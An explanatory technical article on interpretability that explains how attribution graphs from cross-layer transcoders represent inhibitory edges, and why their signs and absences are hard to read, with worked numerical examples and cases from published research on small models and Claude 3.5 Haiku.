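# Inhibitory edges in attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders

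## How an attribution graph is built from a cross-layer transcoder

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next token (a word or piece of a word) on one prompt. Most of its nodes are *features*, which are units that respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as mentions of Michael Jordan, or promote a recognisable kind of output. Each edge has a signed number, which is positive if one node pushed another up and negative, or inhibitory, if it pushed the other down. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces how an 18-layer research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features related to basketball had positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football".

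How much we can learn about the model from such a negative number depends on how the graph was built. Researchers build a substitute for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, adjust it until it matches the model on the prompt, and trace influences in the substitute rather than in the model itself. The main part of the substitute is a *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT.

### The model underneath

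A transformer, the type of network used in most current language models, keeps a vector called the *residual stream* for each token position in the prompt. It starts as the token's *embedding*, a learned vector for that token, and every layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

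Attention layers and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) both add to the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several *heads*. A head's QK circuit (query and key) determines how strongly a position draws on itself and on each earlier position, and these strengths are called the *attention pattern*. Its OV circuit (output and value) determines what the head copies from those positions. MLP layers work within a single position, passing its vector through a large set of neurons. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a number that grows with the vector's size, called the *normalization denominator*.

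Neurons make poor nodes for an attribution graph. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, probably because models have more concepts to represent than neurons. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software library of that name, adds that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is really firing.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A *transcoder* is a second network trained to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It uses far more units than the MLP, and only a few of these units, called features, are active at a time. Unlike the better-known sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input and so decomposes a representation, a transcoder decomposes the MLP's computation. It bridges the MLP's nonlinear step, so one can trace influence from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

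In an ordinary, per-layer transcoder, a feature contributes only to the output of its own layer. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define the activations of all features at layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at that layer and $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is the encoder matrix. Each feature owns one row of this matrix, its encoder vector. The inner product of that vector with the residual stream is the feature's *preactivation*. JumpReLU leaves a preactivation unchanged if it exceeds the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so an activation is never negative. The CLT then rebuilds the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ as

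$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

The sum runs over the features of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. A feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, so a feature in the first of $L$ layers has $L$ decoder vectors and a feature in the last layer has one. The average is about $L/2$ per feature, which is the main reason CLTs take more compute to train than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

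CLTs need extra resources, but they produce shorter graphs. Models often amplify a piece of information over many layers, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for it at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained both kinds on GPT-2 for a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. They found that CLTs generally captured more of the computation at a given sparsity, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though they note that the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse.

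Training minimises two quantities at once. One is the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, summed over layers. The other is a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\|\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

in which $\mathbf{W}_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ strings together all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Since tanh rises quickly from zero and then levels off, the penalty acts roughly as a fixed charge for each active feature and depends much less on how strongly the feature is active.

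Sparsity makes a feature easier to interpret, because a feature that is active on few inputs is more likely to represent one thing that a person can name. It also helps keep the graph small enough to study. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest CLT has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active. Even then, the graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it before they look at it.

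### Three models, only one of which the graph describes

Building an attribution graph involves three models that are easy to mix up. The *original model* is the language model itself, with its neurons and attention heads.

The *replacement model* is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Its attention layers compute their own patterns as usual, and each CLT layer receives whatever the altered layers before it produce, including vectors unlike any in its training data, so small errors compound. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. They kept only cases in which the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy tokens, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. Even so, the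 replacement model matches the original far too poorly to explain what the original did on a given prompt.

The *local replacement model* closes this gap for one prompt at a time. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators, and the error, which is the difference between each true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it. They build these values into the replacement model as constants. At every layer and position, the features' contribution plus the error equals the true MLP output, so all activations and logits exactly match the original model's.

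The error terms guarantee that agreement by definition, so it would hold even for a badly trained CLT, only with larger errors. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Exact outputs on the prompt do not show that the two models use the same mechanism, or that they would respond alike if someone perturbed a feature. The attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so anything it implies about the original model, including about inhibition, is a hypothesis.

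### What freezing makes possible

The constants serve a second purpose besides matching the outputs. They turn the influence of one feature on another into simple addition.

Take a single attention head. Its output at position $c$ is a weighted sum over positions,

$$\sum_{c'} \alpha_{c' \to c}\; OV\,\mathbf{x}_{c'}$$

where $\alpha_{c' \to c}$ is the attention from position $c$ to position $c'$, and $OV$ is the head's copying matrix. In the original model the weights $\alpha$ themselves depend on the residual stream. A feature that changes the residual stream can change what the head copies and also where it copies from, and no single number per feature describes the result. With $\alpha$ fixed, the head is nothing but a matrix multiplication. Normalization works the same way. In the original, a large addition to the residual stream raises the denominator and so shrinks everything else in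 the vector, while with a fixed denominator the step only multiplies by a constant. The MLPs, which would be the remaining obstacle, are gone: in their place stand decoder vectors multiplied by feature activations, plus constant errors.

Every step back along the residual stream from a feature is linear. The feature's preactivation is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier node that reaches it, and the weight of an edge is that node's term. Some implementations give the encoder and decoder a bias, which adds a constant to the sum. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call these values exact, conditional on the model's attention patterns and normalization denominators. This condition matters a good deal for inhibition, because a model can also suppress a feature by attending to other positions or by increasing the normalization denominator, and neither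 effect has a term in the sum.

The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives terms of +5, +1 and −2. Its preactivation is 4, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 4. Without the −2, its activation would be 6. Without the +5, its preactivation would be −1, so its activation would be zero and it would contribute nothing downstream. The edges into a feature therefore add up, but the effect of a perturbation along a chain of edges stops being proportional to its size once a feature crosses its threshold.

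### Nodes, and which way the edges run

| Node | What it stands for | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | One active CLT feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding | One token of the prompt | Yes | No |
| Error | The gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, at one layer and position | Yes | No |
| Output | The logit of one candidate next token | No | Yes |

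Edges run from earlier layers to later ones and never from a later position back to an earlier one, so the graph has no loops. Tracing an influence backwards ends at an embedding or an error node. An embedding is a satisfying endpoint because it is part of the prompt. An error node has no inputs and no interpretation, so an inhibitory edge that starts there shows a negative effect on its target without explaining the cause.

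By default, the graph has no nodes for features with zero activation. It also has no nodes for attention heads, whose copying is included in the edges. An edge from a feature on one word to a feature on a later word sums every path between them through OV circuits and the residual stream. The graph therefore includes the information a head moved, but does not show why the head attended to that position.

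The software computes the edges one target at a time. For each feature or output node, it runs a backward pass, the standard procedure for finding how a quantity depends on everything computed before it, with the derivatives blocked at the frozen parts. Each pass yields the terms of all earlier nodes, and the total computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Output nodes cover only the most probable next tokens. According to Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer includes the top ten by default, or fewer if fewer already account for 95% of the probability.

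### Where the method came from, and who can use it

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, first used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. They trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and showed that the resulting circuits separate into a part that depends on the input and a part that does not. Freezing attention patterns is an older practice that comes from work on small attention-only models.

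Anthropic published two companion papers on March 27, 2025. Ameisen and colleagues described the method, which keeps the core logic of the 2024 work and adds cross-layer features, error nodes, more global pruning and an interactive display. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the 30-million-feature CLT. Haiku is a closed model, and Anthropic has not released its training framework, so outsiders can browse the published Haiku graphs but cannot compute new ones.

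For open models the standard tool is circuit-tracer, which participants in Anthropic's Fellows program built with Decode Research. It began with per-layer transcoders, and Neuronpedia, an open-source interpretability platform, announced support for CLTs with version 0.2.0. The documentation for version 0.5.0, in a copy from a fork of the project, lists CLTs for only three models, Gemma-2 (2B), Llama-3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS (20B), and only per-layer transcoders for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. One likely reason is the amount of compute CLTs require. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Many graphs of open models therefore come from per-layer transcoders. Their edges are calculated in the same way, but a single influence may be spread over a longer chain.

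Neuronpedia also hosts circuit-tracer in the browser and accepts graphs from other software. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* a new kind of graph on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, which adds nodes for attention using a method from the research group OpenMOSS. They also reported that circuit-tracer now supports Top-K transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active instead of using a threshold. Neuronpedia's home page still listed the circuit tracer in August 2026.

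Researchers who need a CLT that nobody has released can train one with CLT-Forge (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which is available under the MIT licence. The demonstration run, on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on eight H100s. CLT-Forge passes the trained CLT to circuit-tracer, which also keeps attention frozen when it computes the graph.

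## What a negative edge measures

An edge weight is how much one node contributed to another node's preactivation, or to a logit, on one prompt. A weight of −1.5 means that the target's preactivation is 1.5 lower than it would be without that contribution, if everything else reaching the target stays the same. Removing a feature usually changes the target's other inputs too, so a negative edge is evidence only that the feature suppresses the target directly.

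### The edge formula

Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$. The source's share of the target's preactivation depends on how much of what it wrote to the residual stream arrives at the target's layer and position. At each layer from $\ell_s$ up to the one just before the target's, the source adds its activation times its decoder vector for that layer. A matrix $J$ carries each addition forward to the target, where the encoder vector picks out the part that counts. Ameisen and colleagues write the result as

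$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation. $J$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the residual stream at the target for a small change at the source. The triangle means the calculation treats MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants. The sum stops before $\ell_t$ because a feature reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP writes to it. Two features in the same layer therefore never have an edge between them, so neither can inhibit the other directly.

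Apart from any bias, these weights add up to the target's preactivation:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

(The published formula has $w$ where this one has $A$, but the accompanying text describes the sum of the incoming edges.)

Many earlier circuit methods could only estimate edges from gradients, which Hanna and colleagues describe as faster than removing features one at a time but lower in quality. The estimate can even have the wrong sign, because a gradient through an MLP's neurons describes the effect of a tiny change in the source, and removing the source may move the target in the opposite direction. Transcoders avoid this problem because they bypass the MLP's neurons. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined transcoders with sparse autoencoders and found that the graph through the OV and MLP circuits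 became strictly linear, so they could compute a node's causal effect without a linear approximation.

### Where the minus sign comes from

Since an activation is never negative, the minus sign of an inhibitory edge has to come from $w$. A feature inhibits another when the vector it writes, on reaching the target, has a negative dot product with the target's encoder vector. The same feature can excite one target and inhibit another in the same forward pass. If its activation doubles while the frozen quantities stay fixed, all its outgoing edges double in magnitude and keep their signs.

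The weight $w$ is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either continues along the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the attention weight and the head's OV matrix. Attention weights are never negative, so they affect the size of a path's contribution but not its sign. The sign depends on the decoder vector, the OV matrices along the path and the encoder vector.

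If the source and target are on different tokens, every path between them goes through at least one attention head. If they are on the same token, some paths run straight up the residual stream. The combined strength of these direct paths, before multiplication by the source's activation, is the pair's *virtual weight*, which is the same on every prompt. The contribution from paths through attention heads changes with the attention pattern.

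Paths of opposite sign can cancel within a single edge. Suppose a source has an activation of 2.0, a virtual weight of −0.9 onto its target, and attention paths that add up to +0.6. Then $w$ is −0.3 and the edge is −0.6, which looks like mild inhibition but is the sum of −1.8 from the virtual weight and +1.2 from the attention paths. If the heads attend more strongly on another prompt and their paths add up to +1.1, the edge changes from inhibitory to excitatory, at +0.4, even though the activation and virtual weight are the same.

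A cross-layer feature's effects on a target can also cancel without any attention, because the feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Its output at layer 5 might excite the target while its output at layer 8 inhibits it. The graph records only the total, so a weak edge could mean that the two features barely interact or that two strong effects nearly cancel. To find out which, a researcher has to split the edge by layer and by path.

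### How much a given weight amounts to

If a target feature has a threshold of 1.0 and no bias, and receives edges of +3.0, +1.0 and −1.5, its preactivation is 2.5. This is above the threshold, so its activation is also 2.5. Without the inhibitory edge, both would be 4.0 in the local replacement model. The edge therefore reduces the feature's activation by 37.5%.

All the target's outgoing edges shrink by the same 37.5%, because each is the target's activation times an unchanged weight. One negative edge can therefore weaken a large part of the graph. If the edge had been −3.0 or more negative, the preactivation would not have exceeded the threshold, and the target would have dropped out of the graph.

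The figure of −1.5 means little without the other inputs to the same target. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vectors would double all its incoming edges, but the transcoder would still reconstruct the same outputs. This kind of rescaling preserves the signs of the edges and the proportions among the edges into one target, but comparing raw weights between two different target features is not very informative.

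Ameisen and colleagues' interactive display seems to take this into account. In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". For a feature labelled "say '_DA_'", the display lists 35 inputs whose absolute values add up to 1, so they look like shares of the total input. The largest is +0.098, from a feature for the word "digital". Six inputs are negative and together make up 7.5% of the total. The strongest of these, at −0.020, comes from a feature for saying a short acronym. This is only one node in one graph, so we can't infer from it how common inhibition is, but it does show that inhibition can be spread across several small inputs.

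### Edges from tokens and from errors

Embeddings and error nodes have no activation, so their edges have no $a_s$. The weight is

$$A_{s\to t} = v_{out,s}^{T}\; J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell_s\to c_t,\ell_t}\; v_{in,t}$$

where $v_{in,t}$ is the target's encoder vector, if the target is a feature. For an embedding node, $v_{out,s}$ is the token's embedding vector. For an error node, it is the error itself. Either vector can point in any direction relative to the target, so the argument about non-negative activations does not apply and the sign depends on the whole product.

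Edges from features and edges from token embeddings also need different interpretations. An edge always measures the source's effect compared with a source of zero. Zero is an ordinary state for a feature, since almost all features are inactive on almost every token, but no token has an embedding of zero. A negative edge from the embedding of "Jordan" means that the target would be higher if this vector were missing from the sum, which never happens in ordinary text. Whether "Jordan" suppresses the target more than "Smith" would depends on the difference between the two tokens' contributions.

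A negative edge from an error node may not reflect any inhibition in the original model. Suppose the true output of an MLP layer contributes +1.5 to a target, and the CLT's reconstruction of that output contributes +2.0. The error node then contributes −0.5 to make up the difference. The graph shows a negative edge even though the layer excited the target, because the error node corrects the CLT's overestimate. The same −0.5 would appear if the layer inhibited the target and the CLT missed it, so the two cases can't be told apart from the edge alone. Of the six negative inputs to the "say '_DA_'" feature, two come from error nodes.

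### Direct effects and total effects

Hanna and colleagues define an edge's weight as the direct effect of the source on the target. They distinguish this from a feature's total effect, which is the change through all possible pathways if the feature were set to zero. For inhibition, the direct and total effects can have opposite signs.

Removing an inhibitor can lower its target if the inhibitor also excites another feature that feeds the target. Suppose the +3.0 in the earlier example, where the target receives +3.0, +1.0 and −1.5, comes from a feature $m$ with an activation of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.5. The inhibitor $s$ contributes the −1.5 and also excites $m$ through an edge of +1.2. Setting $s$ to zero removes the −1.5, but it also lowers the activation of $m$ from 2.0 to 0.8. This is still above the threshold, so $m$ stays active, and its edge to the target shrinks in proportion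 from +3.0 to +1.2. The target's preactivation therefore falls from 2.5 to 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2.

The contribution of $s$ through $m$ is the share of $m$'s activation that $s$ supplied, multiplied by $m$'s edge to the target:

$$\frac{A_{s\to m}}{a_m}\,A_{m\to t} = \frac{1.2}{2.0}\times 3.0 = 1.8$$

Adding this to the direct effect of −1.5 gives a total effect of +0.3. With more intermediate features, the total effect is the sum over all paths. This sum is correct for the local replacement model as long as the removal does not push any feature across its activation threshold. If one does cross, the paths change.

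This arrangement is called a feed-forward loop, and in the example its two branches have opposite signs. It can be useful because the target then responds mainly to the part of $m$ that $s$ doesn't account for, much like subtracting a known background from a measurement. Someone who looked only at the direct edge would label $s$ a suppressor of the target and wrongly predict the effect of removing it.

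Ameisen and colleagues mention paths "of different signs" between the same two features as one reason their graphs are hard to summarise. They also found, on 20 prompts, that a score counting all paths from a feature to the output predicted the effect of ablating that feature (setting it to zero) better than its direct edge to the output did. But that score is computed from absolute values, so it can show that a feature matters but not whether the net effect of its excitatory and inhibitory paths is positive or negative.

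### Two negative edges in a row

The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its edges, so a path with two inhibitory edges is excitatory. Neuroscientists call this *disinhibition*, where one cell raises another's activity by suppressing a third cell that was inhibiting it.

Now suppose that $s$ affects the target only directly, with an activation of 3.0 and a weight of −0.5, which gives the edge of −1.5. Another feature, $d$, has an edge of −2.0 to $s$. Without $d$, the activation of $s$ would be 5.0, its edge to the target would be −2.5, and the target's preactivation would be 1.5 instead of 2.5. So $d$ raises the target's preactivation by 1.0, even if no edge connects them. A researcher who searched the target's positive inputs for what activated it would not find $d$.

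The graph can show disinhibition only if $d$ suppresses $s$ partially. If $d$ had suppressed $s$ entirely, $s$ would have an activation of zero and no node, so both negative edges would be missing. The target would have a preactivation of 4.0 and two positive inputs, and nothing in the graph would suggest that $d$ had suppressed an inhibitor.

### Edges into the output

An edge into an output node has the same formula, but with the vector that converts the final residual stream into that token's logit in place of the encoder vector. Because a logit has no threshold, each negative edge lowers it by the edge's full value, however much inhibition the logit receives.

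Tokens can still be absent from the graph, because only the most probable candidates have output nodes. In the cases that Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three tokens usually covered 95% of the probability. If a model has pushed a token's probability close to zero, the graph omits both the token and the edges that pushed it down. At the output, the graph therefore shows suppression only of runners-up that are still probable enough to have nodes.

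Negative edges into logits have another complication, which comes from the way the model turns logits into probabilities. It uses the softmax function,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$. If the same constant is added to every logit, the numerator and the denominator grow by the same factor and the probabilities do not change. Only differences between logits matter. A feature can therefore have a negative edge to a token and still make that token more likely, if it lowers the competing tokens further.

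For example, suppose a token has a probability of 65%, and one feature contributes −1.0 to its logit and −2.0 to the logit of every other token. The token's odds are 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Removing the feature would raise the token's logit by 1.0 and every other logit by 2.0. This would divide the odds by $e$, leaving about 0.68, and lower the token's probability to about 41%. The feature therefore adds about 24 percentage points to the token's probability, even though its edge to the token is negative.

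For small changes there is a simple rule:

$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \Delta z_k - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

A contribution lowers a token's probability if it is below the average contribution to all tokens, weighted by each token's probability. The contribution's sign alone does not determine whether the probability rises or falls.

Subtracting the mean logit of the whole vocabulary before computing the edges is a partial remedy, which removes any shift that all tokens share. It does not reproduce the rule above, because the mean gives every token equal weight, and nearly all tokens in a large vocabulary have no realistic chance of coming next. Suppose a feature contributes −1.0 to the logit of the most likely token, −2.0 to that of the only other plausible token, and about zero to the rest. Both edges are still negative after the subtraction, even though the feature raises the most likely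 token's probability.

Readers can also easily lose track of which version a graph uses. The package page for version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, the library by Hanna and colleagues, lists the default number of output tokens but not whether the mean is subtracted. Anyone drawing conclusions from the sign of a single logit edge should check the code that produced it.

### Comparing two tokens

A cleaner approach is to attribute to the difference between two logits. Because everything before the softmax is linear once the nonlinear parts are frozen, a source's contribution to the difference between tokens $b$ and $f$ is just the difference between its two edges:

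$$A_{s\to b-f} = A_{s\to b} - A_{s\to f}$$

Any shift common to both logits cancels in the difference $z_b - z_f$, which equals $\log(p_b/p_f)$, the log odds of one token against the other. A negative edge in such a graph means that the source shifts the odds from $b$ towards $f$. Circuit-tracer supports this method, and Hanna and colleagues write that users can attribute from arbitrary functions of the logits, giving the difference between tokens as an example. However, the user has to choose the second token, and a different choice can reverse the sign of an edge. The comparison also ignores all other tokens.

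Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues describe two main paths in the attribution graph. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and goes through features for saying the name of a sport, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and goes through basketball features, which have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". The first path therefore supports "football" while the second inhibits it, and only the last step of the second path is inhibitory.

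In a graph of the basketball logit minus the football logit, the features for saying a sport would largely disappear, since they help both tokens. The basketball features would stand out, because their positive edge to "basketball" and their negative edge to "football" both increase the difference. We can also be confident that these features favour basketball over football whatever constant we subtract from both logits, because subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change the difference between them.

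It is less clear that the features target football in particular. Raising the logit of "basketball" already makes "football" less probable, since probabilities sum to one. The negative edges are an additional effect, but they might be part of a general lowering of everything unrelated to basketball. The claim that the features suppress a rival sport would be better supported if "football" received a more negative edge than, for example, "piano".

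### Inhibition of a correct answer

A negative edge to a token is not necessarily evidence against that token. One example comes from a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello on a 6×6 board. The model has three layers and about 600,000 parameters, and its top prediction is a legal move 99.3% of the time. One transcoder feature in its last MLP layer is active on boards where the corner square A1 is a legal move, but its output lowers the logit of A1. The cosine similarity between that output and the direction that raises A1's logit is below −0.95, so the feature has almost no other effect. The graph has similar features for other squares.

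This graph is built from the model's weights, without activations from any prompt, so its edges are closer to virtual weights than to the edges of an attribution graph. Their signs arise in the same way, however. This feature is active when A1 is legal, but someone who saw its strong negative edge to A1 might conclude that it detects a reason not to play there.

A possible explanation is that the feature evens out the model's predictions. There are often many legal moves in the middle of a game, and the model does best if it spreads its probability among them. Lowering the logit of A1 raises the probability of every other square. This would fit with the feature being inactive when the model predicts the last move of the game, since only one square is left.

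This explanation is untested. The inhibitory features can make the predictions more even only if they lower the highest logits more than the rest. If they lowered the logits of all legal moves by the same amount, the softmax would leave the odds among those moves unchanged and only make illegal moves more likely.

### Signs inside a supernode

Most published diagrams do not show individual features. Researchers sort features with similar roles into groups called *supernodes* and draw each group as one box, and the arrows between boxes combine many edges. Ameisen and colleagues compute the strength of an arrow from source group $G$ to target group $H$ as a weighted average,

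$$\sum_{j\in H} g_j \sum_{i\in G} A'_{ji}, \qquad g_j = \frac{f_j}{\sum_{k\in H} f_k}$$

where $A'$ is a matrix of edge weights, with $A'_{ji}$ for the edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $f_j$ is the fraction of feature $j$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up the edges from all members of the source group and then averages over the members of the target group. If the entries of $A'$ have signs, positive and negative edges cancel. If they are absolute values, as in the matrix that the same authors use for pruning, nothing cancels but the arrow no longer distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

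The acronym graph contains a small instance of the first problem. Three of the features in its "Group" supernode, which respond to the word "Group" in the prompt, have edges to the "say '_DA_'" feature of +0.007, −0.005 and −0.011. A single arrow of −0.009 would give the correct total but hide the fact that one of the three edges is positive. Grouping the targets can also hide inhibition. If a source excites one member of a target group and inhibits another equally strongly, the arrow can be zero. Inhibition between two members of the same group does not appear at all, because the group is drawn as a single box.

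Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. But they group features by hand, according to whatever aspect matters for the prompt. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes features for the name "Michael", features for other celebrities, and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Features grouped this loosely may have effects of opposite sign on the same target. Before relying on an arrow, positive or negative, a researcher can list the individual edges behind it and split the group wherever the signs differ.

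## Features silenced so completely that they leave the graph

By default, an attribution graph has nodes only for active features, and an edge needs a node at each end. If inhibition brings a feature's preactivation down to the threshold or below, the feature becomes inactive, and neither it nor the edges inhibiting it appear in the graph. A negative edge between two features therefore shows that one weakened the other without switching it off.

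Let $E_t$ be the sum of a target's positive inputs, $I_t$ the total size of its negative inputs and $\theta_t$ its threshold. Leaving aside any bias, the target has a node only if

$$E_t - I_t > \theta_t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad I_t < E_t - \theta_t$$

In the earlier example, the target has a threshold of 1.0 and receives +3.0 and +1.0. An inhibitory edge of −1.5 left it active at 2.5. With an inhibitory edge of −3.2, its preactivation is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so its activation is zero. The target then disappears from the graph, along with the inhibitory edge, the two positive edges and all the edges it would have had to later features.

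The inhibition missing from the graph also has the larger effect. Removing the −3.2 input raises the target's activation from zero to 4.0, while removing the −1.5 input raises it from 2.5 to 4.0.

When inhibition silences a feature completely, the graph doesn't show that the feature is missing. Almost all features are inactive on any given token, most of them presumably because nothing in the text excites them. A feature that received 4.0 of excitation and lost 3.2 of it to an inhibitor is absent in the same way as a feature for French cooking on a prompt about basketball. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes only active features take part in the mechanism, and that this assumption can fail.

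### What the rest of the graph can make up for

Partial inhibition provides some evidence about full inhibition. Suppose the inhibitor in the example has an activation of 3.0 and a weight of −0.5, which gives the edge of −1.5. On a prompt where its activation is 6.4, the same weight would give an edge of −3.2 and silence the target. A researcher who sees the weaker edge can predict this, at least if the influence passes directly through the residual stream. If it passes through attention heads, the weight may differ on the second prompt.

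Attribution graphs contain a biased sample of inhibitory edges, because an edge is missing when its target is silenced. Suppose an inhibitor with a weight of −0.5 has activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four prompts, and the target's other inputs stay the same. The edges are −0.5, −1.5, −2.5 and −3.5. The last one silences the target, so the four graphs contain only three of the edges, with an average of −1.5 instead of −2.0. An inhibitor with the same activations and a weight of −3.5 would silence the target on all four prompts, so its edge to the target would be missing from every graph.

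A suppressed token can also be missing from the graph, even though a logit has no threshold, because only probable tokens get output nodes. In one graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that some refusal features had negative edges to the word "However", which the model still produced. Those edges are visible because the word remained probable despite them. When a token has no output node, researchers can still calculate a feature's direct effect on it from the feature's decoder vectors and the matrix that produces the logits. The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues describes an example from Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature, active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, suppressed numbers below 11 and promoted larger ones.

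Logits are much less helpful if the silenced feature is earlier in the model. Suppose the target in the example has a weight of +0.5 to some token. At an activation of 4.0, it would add 2.0 to that token's logit. When it is silent, it adds nothing, so the token has one fewer positive input and no negative edge that would lead a researcher to the inhibitor.

Researchers can also add a silenced feature to the graph by hand. Its preactivation is still the sum of its inputs, so a backward pass from it gives the +3.0, the +1.0 and the −3.2. It has no outgoing edges, because its activation is zero. But researchers must first decide which feature to add. Ameisen and colleagues point out that using a hypothesis to choose gives up some of the main benefit of attribution graphs, which is that one can explore them without a hypothesis. Adding every inactive feature isn't practical either. The largest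 CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token, so adding all the inactive ones would take more than 100,000 times as many backward passes.

### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found silenced features while studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes makes up facts. They gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat formatting, and it continued with pickleball. The model has no information about a Michael Batkin, but a sentence like this normally ends with a sport, so its original training on text would encourage a guess. When they asked in a chat for a one-word answer to which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it had no definitive record of him. Fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had taught it to avoid guessing in chats.

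To find out how, they computed an attribution graph for the first word of the apology. Features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a parallel path towards the apology outweighed them. That path consisted mainly of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or replies that it has too little information.

The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default, since they received positive edges from features active on chat prompts in general. They also received positive edges from "unknown name" features, whose inputs came from the tokens of Batkin's name and from a generic feature for first names. So the model also seems to treat a name as unfamiliar by default.

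If the model refuses by default, something has to turn the refusal off when it can answer. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that features for familiar people and topics do this, so they asked the same question about Michael Jordan. The model answered "Basketball", and all the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt were inactive or more weakly active. The researchers examined the inputs to those features and found that features related to Michael Jordan had activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

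A default graph for "Basketball" would have had no nodes for the inactive "can't answer" features. It could have shown why the model chose basketball over other sports, but not how it came to answer at all. The researchers knew which features to examine because they had already seen them in the Batkin graph.

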